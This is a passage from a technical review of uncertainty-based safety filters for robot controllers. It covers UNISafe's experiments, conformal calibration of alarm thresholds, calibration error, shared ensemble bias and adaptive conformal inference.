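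| Random runs | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failures only | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| UNISafe | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Measuring uncertainty made no difference with at least 500 random runs. Without any random runs, the ordinary filter did no better than guessing, while UNISafe could still treat the unvisited region as dangerous.

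Unfamiliar places can also be harmless. A car that has avoided the obstacle may leave the mapped area, which is safe but absent from the data. The researchers used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there, because otherwise the filter would have penalized successful avoidance. A robot in the field usually has no access to its true position.

### Block plucking and Jenga

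In the block-plucking simulation, a robot arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, and the top block must come to rest on the bottom one. The task policy was trained with a mild penalty for failures. Seo and colleagues trained the filters on 3,000 of its runs and tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions. An episode counts as unfinished if time runs out before it succeeds or fails.

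| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe with density estimate | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| UNISafe with predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
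| UNISafe with Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The variant based on total uncertainty, which doesn't separate noise from disagreement, had a failure rate two percentage points lower than UNISafe's, although the paper says UNISafe's was the lowest. That difference could be chance. The difference in unfinished episodes is far too large to be chance, and is consistent with false alarms caused by noise.

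The standard version of UNISafe cut failures by ten points compared with the filter that used only labelled failures. Safe successes rose by four points, so most of the avoided failures became unfinished episodes. Its success rate was practically the same as that of the filter trained only on successful runs, and almost all of its gain over that filter came from stopping instead of failing. That is a clear improvement if dropping a block is much worse than a delay.

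Seo and colleagues also tried conservative training, which penalises high safety values for unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty, much as the conservative safety critic does. Failure rates were 33% when the filter learned from recorded data alone and 41% when it also used imagined futures, no better than having no filter.

The filters also supervised a different task policy, trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations. Without a filter, it failed in 44% of episodes. The filter for known failures raised this to 51%, while UNISafe lowered it to 15% but left 28% of episodes unfinished. When the blocks varied in size, weight and friction, the failure rate was 58% without a filter, 62% with the filter for known failures and 31% with UNISafe. A filter that is overconfident about unfamiliar actions can therefore cause more failures than using no filter, because its own corrections may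 lead the robot to fail.

A further experiment is relevant to the choice between a penalty and a gate. The researchers trained a task policy offline and subtracted half of $u$ from its reward at every step. The policy failed in 63% of ordinary episodes and 95% of those with varied blocks. Adding the UNISafe filter reduced these rates to 26% and 36%. The penalty was thus a poor substitute for the gate here, but the comparison is limited because the penalty was based on uncertainty about the dynamics rather than about the risk of a violation, and the paper reports only one penalty strength.

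In the hardware test, a robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top without collapsing the tower. The data consisted of 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 random runs without contact. A human operator steered the arm while UNISafe supervised. UNISafe allowed the careful tilting that the game requires and intervened when the operator tried erratic movements.

Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 runs that had ended in a collapse. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the filter for known failures, although they had given that filter a stricter threshold to offset its inflated safety values, and in 8% with UNISafe. The 95% interval for UNISafe's rate runs from about 3% to 19%, so the advantage is clear but its exact size is uncertain. The replayed actions didn't change in response to the filter's corrections, so the test measures whether UNISafe prevents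 a collapse, but not whether the robot can still finish the task. The tower's arrangement was also fixed, apart from small variations in block positions.

UNISafe's disagreement measure comes from a separate ensemble, which may not reflect the errors of the world model itself. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that measures those errors directly. The filter compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one it infers from the next camera image, and uses the observed errors to set a range of plausible latent states. It then acts on the lowest safety value in that range, so it becomes more cautious when predictions start to fail. This can reveal a mistake that every ensemble member shares, but only after the robot has taken a step and the prediction has failed.

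## Setting the threshold

The gate needs a threshold to decide whether an epistemic variance of, say, 0.4 should trigger the fallback policy. Every threshold allows two kinds of error. In a false alarm, the gate switches to the fallback policy even though the task policy would have been safe. In a missed alarm, the task policy stays in control and violates the constraint.

### False alarms and missed alarms

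Suppose an uncertainty score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in safe situations and 2 in dangerous ones.

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 36% | 5% |
| 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 36% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 63% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the engineer needs a score that better separates safe situations from dangerous ones.

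Missing a dangerous episode usually does more harm than a false alarm, but dangerous episodes are rare and the harm from false alarms accumulates. If one episode in 1,000 is dangerous, and a gate catches 95% of dangerous episodes but interrupts 5% of safe ones, only about one alarm in 54 will be correct.

False alarms also add up within an episode. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per step and steps are independent, $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, of 300-step episodes will have at least one false alarm. To keep that share at 5%, the rate per step would have to be 0.017%. Real steps are not independent, so a rate of 1% per step could affect anywhere from 1% of episodes, if the false alarms all fell in the same few, to all of them, if the false alarms were spread out. The rate per step is therefore a poor predictor of how often the gate will interrupt an episode, so engineers calibrate on whole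 trajectories, the recorded sequences of states and actions.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from held-out scores without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. In the split version, engineers train the model on one part of the data and calibrate the threshold on another, because a model tends to be less uncertain about its own training examples.

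Let $S_1,\dots,S_n$ be the scores of $n$ calibration trajectories and $S_{n+1}$ the score of a new one. The method assumes that these scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. The new score is then equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Write $S_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th smallest calibration score. The new score stays at or below $S_{(k)}$ if it ranks among the $k$ lowest of all $n+1$ scores, so

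$$\Pr\big(S_{n+1} \le S_{(k)}\big) \ge \frac{k}{n+1} .$$

To keep the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$, one chooses $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 100 calibration trajectories and an error rate of 5%, $101 \times 0.95 = 95.95$, so the threshold is the 96th smallest score. A new trajectory exceeds it with a probability of at most 5 in 101, or 4.95%. Using the 95th smallest score, as a plain 95% quantile would suggest, raises that limit to 5.9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the plain quantile and therefore describes its error level as approximate. At 5%, the exact method needs at least 19 trajectories, because no finite threshold meets the bound with fewer. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score.

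The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers could have drawn. Some sets contain unusually low scores and produce a threshold that is too strict, while others produce one that is too lenient. With 100 trajectories, the false-alarm rate is between 1.6% and 9.9% for 95% of calibration sets.

### One score per trajectory

The simplest score for a trajectory is the highest uncertainty at any of its steps. If this score is below the threshold, so is every step's uncertainty, and the bound covers the whole episode. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses this kind of calibration to limit the probability of a false alarm at any point in a successful run. The steps within a run may depend on one another in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026)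 warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a different operator can break exchangeability.

*Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) describes an earlier method that covers many steps by dividing the permitted error among them. The method predicts where other moving agents, such as pedestrians, will go and uses conformal prediction to put a margin around each predicted position. A neural network then alters a reinforcement-learning controller's actions to keep the robot outside these margins. In 1,000 simulated runs among four other agents, the filter cut collisions from 49 to 10 and time-outs from 14 to 8. The average time to the goal rose from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds, compared with 10.1 seconds for a version whose margins assumed normally distributed errors.

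Dividing the allowed error among time steps requires a lot of data. Strawn and his co-authors allow an error of 1% over 80 steps, so each step gets 0.0125%. With their 1,000 calibration trajectories, the formula gives $k = 1{,}001$, one more than the number of scores, and their algorithm sets the margin to infinity. A finite margin would need at least 7,999 trajectories, whereas using the maximum score from each trajectory would need only 99 for the same 1%. The margins in the experiments were finite, so the 99% coverage in the paper was measured rather than guaranteed for 80 steps. The method also assumes that the other agents don't react to the robot. For cases where behaviour changes, they suggest adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the margins during operation.

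A single threshold for the whole episode can be too strict in one phase and too lenient in another, for instance because uncertainty normally rises when a gripper touches an object. *Foresight* (2026), a failure detector for long manipulation tasks, lets the threshold vary with the step $t$:

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + \hat q\,\sigma_t .$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at that step, and $\sigma_t$ measures how much those scores vary. To find $\hat q$, the method computes each calibration run's largest deviation, $\max_t (s_t - \mu_t)/\sigma_t$, and takes a quantile of these values. For example, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ might be 0.2 and 0.05 while the robot approaches an object, and 0.6 and 0.1 during contact. With $\hat q = 3$, the thresholds are 0.35 and 0.90, so a score of 0.5 triggers the alarm during the approach but not during contact.

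The proof requires the calibration runs and the new run to be compared with $\mu_t$ on equal terms. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) ensures this by computing the average from one set of runs and the deviations from another. *Foresight* uses the same runs for both, so each run pulls the average towards itself. This makes the calibration deviations slightly too small and the threshold slightly too low.

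### UNISafe's two error rates

The maximum is sensitive to noise, because one erratic uncertainty estimate can determine the score of an entire trajectory. Seo and colleagues found that it led to thresholds so high that UNISafe missed many unfamiliar transitions. They therefore use two error rates. The first, $\alpha_{\text{trans}}$, is the share of transitions within a trajectory that may exceed the threshold. The trajectory's score $Q_i$ is the $(1-\alpha_{\text{trans}})$ quantile of its uncertainties, so a few outliers don't affect it. The second, $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, is the share of trajectories that may break this rule, and the threshold $\hat\epsilon$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}) \rceil$-th smallest of the $Q_i$. For a new trajectory from the same distribution,

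$$\Pr\big(\text{at least a share } 1-\alpha_{\text{trans}} \text{ of its transitions have } u \le \hat\epsilon\big) \ge 1-\alpha_{\text{cal}} .$$

The table shows the settings for the three tasks. For 95% of calibration sets, the true share of trajectories that break the rule falls within the range in the last column. This range comes from a formula that Seo and colleagues quote for the effect of a particular calibration set.

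| Task | Trajectories | Both error rates | Threshold | Range of the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | 500 | 5% | 476th smallest | 3.3% to 7.1% |
| Block plucking | 100 | 5% | 96th smallest | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| Jenga | 30 | 10% | 28th smallest | 2.1% to 22.1% |

The first error rate weakens the protection against false alarms. At 5%, a trajectory of 300 transitions is allowed 15 above the threshold, so the guarantee would still hold if every episode contained several false alarms. The guarantee also covers only the recognition of familiar transitions. Seo and colleagues call it a component-level assurance because the robot's safety also depends on the value function and the fallback policy, which are learned through reinforcement learning and have no such guarantee.

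One test on the Dubins car raised and lowered the threshold by 0.3. The training data contained no trajectories that entered the forbidden region, so the filter could detect the danger only from uncertainty.

| Threshold | Safe states rejected | Unsafe states accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 15% | 4% | 0.90 |
| Calibrated | 7% | 5% | 0.94 |
| 0.3 higher | 2% | 57% | 0.71 |

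A threshold that is too high does far more damage here than one that is too low. The test compared the calibrated threshold with only two alternatives, so it shows that the calibrated value is reasonable, though not necessarily the best.

### Missed alarms need examples of failure

Calibration on in-distribution data limits only false alarms, so it did not guarantee the accuracy on unsafe states measured in that test. Such data contain no information about how high the score will be in an unfamiliar danger. Even a random score would satisfy the conformal bound, but at an error rate of 5% it would raise the alarm in only about 5% of dangerous trajectories, the same proportion as in safe ones.

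*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that monitors a surgical robot imitating human demonstrations. Its threshold is set using only successful runs. With the wrist camera, the detector caught 95.6% of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. Over four training runs, the averages were 93.4% and 4.7%. Only the false-alarm rate has a conformal bound. The detection rate applies to the 20 kinds of failure tested, and the researchers deliberately induced 230 of the 320 failures, so other failures might be harder to detect. When the detector caught a failure, the alarm came on average about a second after the failure began, which may be too late for some fallback policies.

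To limit missed alarms, one applies the conformal argument to failures. This is class-conditional conformal prediction, which calibrates separately for each class of situation, here the unsafe class. Let $U_{(j)}$ be the $j$-th smallest uncertainty among $m$ examples of failure, and let the gate switch whenever the uncertainty is at least $U_{(j)}$. If a new failure is exchangeable with the examples, then

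$$\Pr(\text{missed alarm}) \le \frac{j}{m+1} .$$

Shithil and Liu chose SEVI's thresholds by hand, with the help of 50 failed runs. With that many failures, even the lowest of their scores gives a bound of only 1 in 51, or about 2%, so the runs could not support a stronger guarantee.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) proves that this limit applies to every rule that uses only the order of the scores. If such a rule guarantees a miss rate of at most $\epsilon$ from $m$ failures, its false-alarm rate is at least $1-(m+1)\epsilon$. With 50 failures and a target of 1%, at least 49% of safe situations must trigger an alarm. A threshold alone cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 51 unless it always triggers the alarm, so the best such a rule can do is raise the alarm regardless of the score in 49% of cases and use the lowest threshold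 in the rest.

When the calibration data contain enough failures for the chosen target, the false-alarm rate depends on the quality of the score. Luo and colleagues tested a driver warning system that predicts the movements of nearby cars and raises an alarm when one is likely to come too close. Most of their experiments used about 50 unsafe examples for calibration, and the false-alarm rate was below 1% in many settings.

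Luo and colleagues recommend calibrating on about 30 failures for a miss rate of 5%, far fewer than a standard statistical test would need. But this guarantee, too, is an average over calibration sets. If the threshold is the lowest of 30 failure scores, the average miss rate is at most 3.2%, yet about 21% of calibration sets give a threshold that misses more than 5% of failures. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 failures. Misses can also occur together. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less so for a company with a large fleet.

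Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, extend the method to whole trajectories. In one of their simulations, an aircraft taxis along a runway and estimates its position from camera images. A fault occurs when the estimate is further from the truth than the controller can tolerate. The gate only has to raise the alarm by the time of the first fault, because the fallback policy is in control from then on. Each calibration trajectory with a fault therefore contributes one score, recorded at its first fault. With $m$ such trajectories and a chosen risk $\delta$,

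$$\Pr(\text{missed alarm}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{m+1} + \text{TV} .$$

The last term is the total variation distance between the distributions of first faults in the calibration data and in operation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two give any event. The gate itself can cause a difference, because switching changes which states the system visits. Sinha and colleagues remove the term by collecting the calibration data with the same controller and a monitor that has access to the true position and switches exactly when a fault occurs, provided the environment also stays the same. Each example is then a fault in the position estimate from which the fallback policy recovered, so the data can be collected without crashing an aircraft. For a total miss rate of 5%, the method needs at least 20 faults.

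Conformal methods can also limit violations directly, without an uncertainty score. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy known to be safe and cap the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid x)} \le \beta$$

for every action $a$ in every context $x$. With a low $\beta$, the agent behaves almost like the safe policy, and with a high one, almost like the new policy. The method uses importance sampling to estimate the risk at each $\beta$ from the safe policy's records. It searches from cautious values towards bolder ones and keeps the highest $\beta$ up to which every estimate, with a correction for limited data, stays within the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues treat each action as a separate decision, such as an answer to a medical question, so their bound doesn't directly cover a danger that builds up over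 an episode.

### Costly states on a power grid

Zhang, whose grid controller measures uncertainty about a mixture of reward and constraint cost, also sets the threshold from bad outcomes. Here, a bad outcome is one where the learned policy does worse than a reference policy. For states held out from training, Zhang compares the long-run constraint cost $J_C$ and reward $J_R$ under the learned policy with the values $J_C^\star$ and $J_R^\star$ under the reference policy:

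$$\Delta C = \max(0,\, J_C - J_C^\star), \qquad \Delta R = \max(0,\, J_R^\star - J_R) .$$

A state is critical if either gap exceeds its tolerance. The threshold is the $\epsilon_{\text{miss}}$ quantile of epistemic uncertainty across the critical states. At $\epsilon_{\text{miss}} = 10\%$, about 90% of these states have uncertainty at or above the threshold, which triggers the optimisation-based fallback controller. Because a shortfall in reward alone can make a state critical, some switches to the fallback may save money without improving constraint satisfaction.

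The reference policy must be close to optimal in both reward and constraint cost. If it violated constraints as often as the learned policy, $\Delta C$ would be zero and the dangerous states might not count as critical. The comparison also requires a simulator in which both policies can start from the same state. Zhang describes the reference only as optimal. In the larger of the two test networks, it appears to be an offline model predictive controller, which plans ahead using a model of the grid. That controller incurred no constraint cost in any evaluated episode.

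That network has 907 connection points, and the controller sets 286 variables at every step. The critical calibration states had gaps more than three times the tolerance and came from synthetic disturbances such as load surges, losses of solar power and price spikes. At $\epsilon_{\text{miss}} = 10\%$, the fallback controller took over in 75.8% of the test episodes. This removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost in critical states and 90.7% of the reward shortfall. At 20%, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess cost.

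Handing over a random 75.8% of episodes to the fallback controller would remove up to about 76% of the excess cost on average, and handing over a random 61.5% would remove up to about 62%. Choosing episodes by the uncertainty estimate removes at least 18 and 26 percentage points more, respectively, but much of the reduction comes from using the fallback controller so often. Zhang doesn't report how many switches were unnecessary, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

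The clearest evidence for the uncertainty estimate comes from comparing it with four standard detectors of unfamiliar data. All recognised out-of-distribution episodes well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Zhang's largest ensemble scored 0.986 and the best of the other four scored 0.977. They differed much more in how well they ranked these episodes by harm. The rank correlation with the reward gap was 0.61 for Zhang's estimate and between −0.22 and −0.16 for the other four. The correlation with the constraint-cost gap was 0.46 for Zhang's estimate and between 0.04 and 0.11 for the others. A detector that reliably recognises unfamiliar episodes can therefore still be a poor basis for deciding when to trigger the fallback.

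Zhang uses the quantile without a correction, so the permitted miss rate is a target for the calibration states and isn't guaranteed for new ones. The correction hardly matters when there are many critical states. Whether real emergencies resemble the synthetic disturbances matters more. The threshold also has to be set again for every trained ensemble, because the scale of the uncertainty differs between ensembles.

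### Expected calibration error and rare dangers

A gate that also tests the estimated risk needs that estimate to match observed frequencies. Among all situations with an estimated risk of 10%, about 10% should lead to a violation. Expected calibration error measures how far a set of predictions departs from this ideal. One sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by their estimated probability. In each bin, one compares the average estimate $\bar q_b$ with the observed rate of violations $\bar y_b$, and then averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

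$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{M} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\bar y_b - \bar q_b\big| .$$

A low expected calibration error can hide serious errors in rare situations because large bins dominate the average. Suppose the delivery robot that fails on icy ramps meets 9,900 ordinary situations, with an estimated and observed risk of 1%, and 100 icy ramps, with an estimated risk of 5% and an observed risk of 60%. The expected calibration error is only $0.01 \times 0.55 = 0.0055$, but a gate with a risk threshold of 20% would never switch to the fallback, and the ramps would cause 60 of the 159 violations. Similarly, SEVI's calibration error of 0.07 could mean that every estimate is off by 7 percentage points or that 7% of the estimates are completely wrong.

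Errors can also cancel within a bin. If half the situations are harmless, the other half have a risk of 20%, and the critic estimates 10% for all of them, the expected calibration error is zero. The estimates are still useless to a gate, because they are the same in both halves.

Conformal bounds can hide rare cases in the same way. A gate with a 5% false-alarm rate over all trajectories could interrupt every run of one task, if that task makes up 5% of the runs and the others have no false alarms. Calibrating and reporting each class separately prevents this if the engineers know which classes matter and have examples of each. A small sample can expose a large error. If 30 of 50 icy ramps ended in a violation, the 95% interval for the true risk would run from 46% to 72%, far above the critic's estimate of 5%.

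## When the estimate is confidently wrong

A gate based on epistemic uncertainty fails when the learner is wrong but its uncertainty stays low. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues found this failure in the recurrent state space model, a widely used latent world model that keeps a memory of earlier steps (*Biased Dreams*, 2026). Each new camera image corrects the latent state while a robot acts, but there are no images when the robot learns from imagined futures, so every prediction builds on the one before.

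### Imagined futures drift back to familiar states

Berger and colleagues trained five such models on each of four simulated tasks, one in which a cart swings up a pole and three in which different robots run or hop. Each model had a separate ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state, and the ensemble's disagreement served as the epistemic uncertainty. For each model, they picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, then used the model to predict ten 50-step futures from each. To measure the true error, they converted the predicted latent states into body positions and compared these with the positions that the same actions produced in the simulator.

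The error grew whether the model started from familiar or unfamiliar states. Disagreement stayed low throughout when the start was familiar. When it was unfamiliar, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the same low level, because the imagined states drifted towards regions with plenty of training data. By contrast, when a model that predicts positions and speeds directly, without a latent state, started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement was also high.

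As the predictions drift toward the training data, disagreement can fall while the error grows. Suppose a robot stays 10 units away from anything in its training data, but its model predicts that each step cuts this distance by 30%. After five steps, the predicted distance is only 1.7 units, which is off by 8.3 units. If disagreement is proportional to the predicted distance, it has fallen by 83%.

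Some of the fall in disagreement from unfamiliar starts may come from how they were selected, since states with extreme disagreement are partly extreme by chance. The familiar starts are better evidence, because the same effect would make their disagreement rise later, yet it stayed low while the error grew. Evidence for the drift itself is more tentative, because it comes from two-dimensional maps of the latent space, which Berger and colleagues treat as a source of observations rather than definitive findings.

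The imagined futures also included more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator, probably because the familiar regions contain mostly successful behaviour. None of the tasks had a safety constraint, but the same drift could make a dangerous action look safe. UNISafe, the latent safety filter that counts unfamiliar transitions as failures, relies on this kind of ensemble. A single transition above its threshold marks a whole route as unsafe, which gives it some protection. But if the first unfamiliar step stays just below the threshold, the drift can keep the filter from flagging anything that follows. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve the problem and that the world model has to change.

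### Errors that every ensemble member shares

An ensemble can also be wrong about the very next step. Its disagreement shows how far the networks differ from one another, which is only one part of the expected squared error:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} .$$

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, argue that common methods capture at most the variance, because measuring the bias would require knowing the truth. Regularisation, which keeps networks smooth so that they can learn from limited data, can bias all members of an ensemble in the same direction. In one simulated example, the true curve oscillated rapidly in a region with almost no noise. The networks all missed the oscillations in the same way, so they disagreed little and the error appeared as noise.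 If a prediction is off by $b$ and the true noise variance is $\sigma^2$, the noise variance that best fits the data is $\sigma^2 + b^2$.

When the networks in an ensemble learn a shared error as noise, any test that compares their disagreement with noise becomes weaker. UPSi, the predictive safety filter with an ensemble of dynamics models, can require noise to make up at least 90% of the total variance. If the standard deviation is 1 cm for noise and 0.5 cm for disagreement, noise makes up 80% of the variance and the test fails. If the networks also share an error of 2 cm, the learned noise variance rises from 1 to 5 cm², noise makes up 95% of the total, and the test passes even though the model is less accurate. UPSi partly compensates by widening its predicted sets when noise increases.

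*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) introduces 13 data sets to measure what each uncertainty method misses. For each data set, it is possible to compute which true functions remain plausible after the learner has seen the data. For squared error, the paper defines epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the plausible true values plus the squared distance between their mean and the learner's prediction. If the plausible risks of an action have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, but the safety critic predicts 5%, the two terms are 0.0025 and 0.0225. A method that measures only the variance therefore captures a tenth of the total. Most of the 17 methods tested followed the variance more closely than the total. Two methods based on Gaussian processes came closest to the total.

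How much an ensemble misses may depend on the setting. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that ensembles capture the uncertainty caused by randomness in training, which appeared to be the largest part in its experiments. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) suggests that ensembles of larger models can detect a larger share of the uncertainty. That is encouraging for large language models, but we can infer little from it about the small networks that many robots use to predict their own movements.

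### Separating ignorance from chance

Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are hard to tell apart in practice. *Position*, the critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, cites a comparison of methods ranging from ensembles to Gaussian processes and evidential networks, in which the rank correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates was 0.8 to 0.999. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

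Some correlation between epistemic uncertainty and noise is legitimate, because noisy situations take more data to learn. With $n$ observations and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the uncertainty about the mean is $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so a hundred observations with a standard deviation of 10 leave as much uncertainty as a single observation with a standard deviation of 1. But the correlation should weaken when the amount of data varies widely between situations. If it stays close to 1, the gate will raise false alarms for noisy but familiar actions like the rim grip.

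*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a network to predict the reducible error and another to predict how ambiguous the labels are. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions worse. However, the benchmarks include information about how ambiguous each example is, for instance labels from several people. A robot would have to repeat the same action in the same state to get comparable information.

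An experiment with simulated buses shows how easily a failure to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty can be misread. In *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) train a controller that decides how long buses wait at stops, to prevent bunching. Passenger numbers and traffic stay random however much data the controller has. The original design combined a penalty on disagreement among the critics, meant for epistemic uncertainty, with a term based on the size of the network weights, meant for aleatoric uncertainty. The table gives the average reward over the last 100 training episodes in three runs.

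| Version | Average reward |
|---|---|
| RE-SAC with ten critics | −435,000 |
| Baseline without either term | −504,000 |
| Weight term without the disagreement penalty ("Aleatoric-Only") | −519,000 |
| Disagreement penalty without the weight term ("Epistemic-Only") | −926,000 |

Zhang and colleagues reject the "Epistemic-Only" result as proof that the disagreement had picked up the randomness of the traffic and that penalising it made the controller far too pessimistic. That version also lacked another training term, and one of its three runs did far worse than the rest. In a stricter comparison, the full method did worse in all three runs than the same method without the weight term, so the apparent benefit of combining the two terms didn't hold up.

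The result was clearer in another controlled comparison, where training each critic on the mean of ten estimates instead of the lowest raised late-training reward by about 24,000 and changed the average error of the value estimates from −673 to +16. Using the lowest estimate had made the values much too low. A safety critic that uses the highest risk estimate would instead overestimate risk and cause false alarms. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the higher of two estimates is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54.

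### Policies that find the critic's mistakes

Errors do more harm when a policy searches for them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, warns that a policy trained to maximise predicted return can find and exploit the blind spots of a learned model. The same can happen with a safety critic. Suppose 100 possible actions all have a true risk of 10%, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Each action has a 5% chance of an estimate below 5%, so an agent that searches all 100 for such an estimate has a 99% chance of finding one. The conservative safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues searches in this way, drawing up to 100 actions, though it first inflates the risk estimates of actions the policy prefers.

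*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that a reward critic can be wrong without doing harm as long as it ranks the actions correctly, whereas a cost critic that underestimates costs may lead to an unsafe policy. The paper therefore adds a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation to the estimated cost. If the critics in the example share the error of 3 points and differ from one another by only 1 point, adding two standard deviations raises each estimate by 2 points, and the chance of finding an action that passes falls from 99% to 63%. The correction helps, but its size depends on how much the critics disagree, which doesn't include the error they share.

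### Adjusting the error level after every step

A threshold calibrated before deployment can't respond if conditions later change. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) adjusts the threshold during operation. The method requires observing the true outcome soon after each prediction, as when a robot predicts its next position and then observes it.

Let $s_t$ be the prediction error at step $t$ and $q_t$ the largest error the method allows for. The method sets $q_t$ to the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile of earlier errors. If $s_t$ exceeds $q_t$, the step counts as a miss and $\text{err}_t = 1$. Otherwise, $\text{err}_t = 0$. With a target miss rate $\alpha$ and a step size $\lambda$, the method then updates

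$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t) .$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the allowed range, and a step without a miss raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. The changes cancel when one step in five is a miss.

The long-run bound follows from two facts. The level $\alpha_t$ cannot move far outside the interval from 0 to 1, because below 0 the range becomes infinite, so the next step can't be a miss and $\alpha_t$ rises again. Above 1 the opposite happens. Each update changes the level by less than $\lambda$, so it always stays between $-\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

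$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha - \text{err}_t) ,$$

and since $\alpha_{T+1}$ lies in that interval,

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1)+\lambda}{\lambda T} .$$

This holds for any sequence of errors, without assuming exchangeability. With the values above and $\alpha_1 = \alpha$, the right-hand side is $17/T$, so up to 37 of the first 100 steps could be misses. Only an excess of misses matters for safety, and the same derivation limits that excess more tightly. Because $\alpha_{T+1}$ is at least $-\lambda$, there can be at most $\alpha T + 1 + \alpha_1/\lambda$ misses, or 25 in the first 100 steps.

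Gibbs and Candès tested the method on predictions of stock-price volatility, with a target miss rate of 10%. It performed well on all 12 stocks, while a fixed level failed badly on some, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. A larger step size makes the method react faster to such changes but also makes the range fluctuate more.

The bound limits the average frequency of misses, but not when they occur. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore describes the guarantee as weaker than that of ordinary conformal prediction. A car could have no misses on an open road and several in the last second before an obstacle. A rule that made no use of the data would meet a 20% target for misses if it set an unlimited error range on four steps out of five and a range of zero width on the fifth. A miss means only that the prediction was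 further off than the range allowed, which is different from a constraint violation.

### ACoFi's adaptive switching threshold

In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), the update decides when a latent safety filter switches to its fallback policy. The method, ACoFi, starts from $Q(z,a)$, the learned safety value of latent state $z$ if the next action is $a$. After each action, the filter observes the next latent state $z'$ and recomputes the value as

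$$R = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma\min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big\} ,$$

where $\ell$ is the safety margin and $\gamma$ the discount. If $R$ is lower than $Q(z,a)$, the action has turned out less safe than predicted, and the difference is the error $s_t$. Errors in the safe direction count as zero. The task policy's next action goes ahead only if

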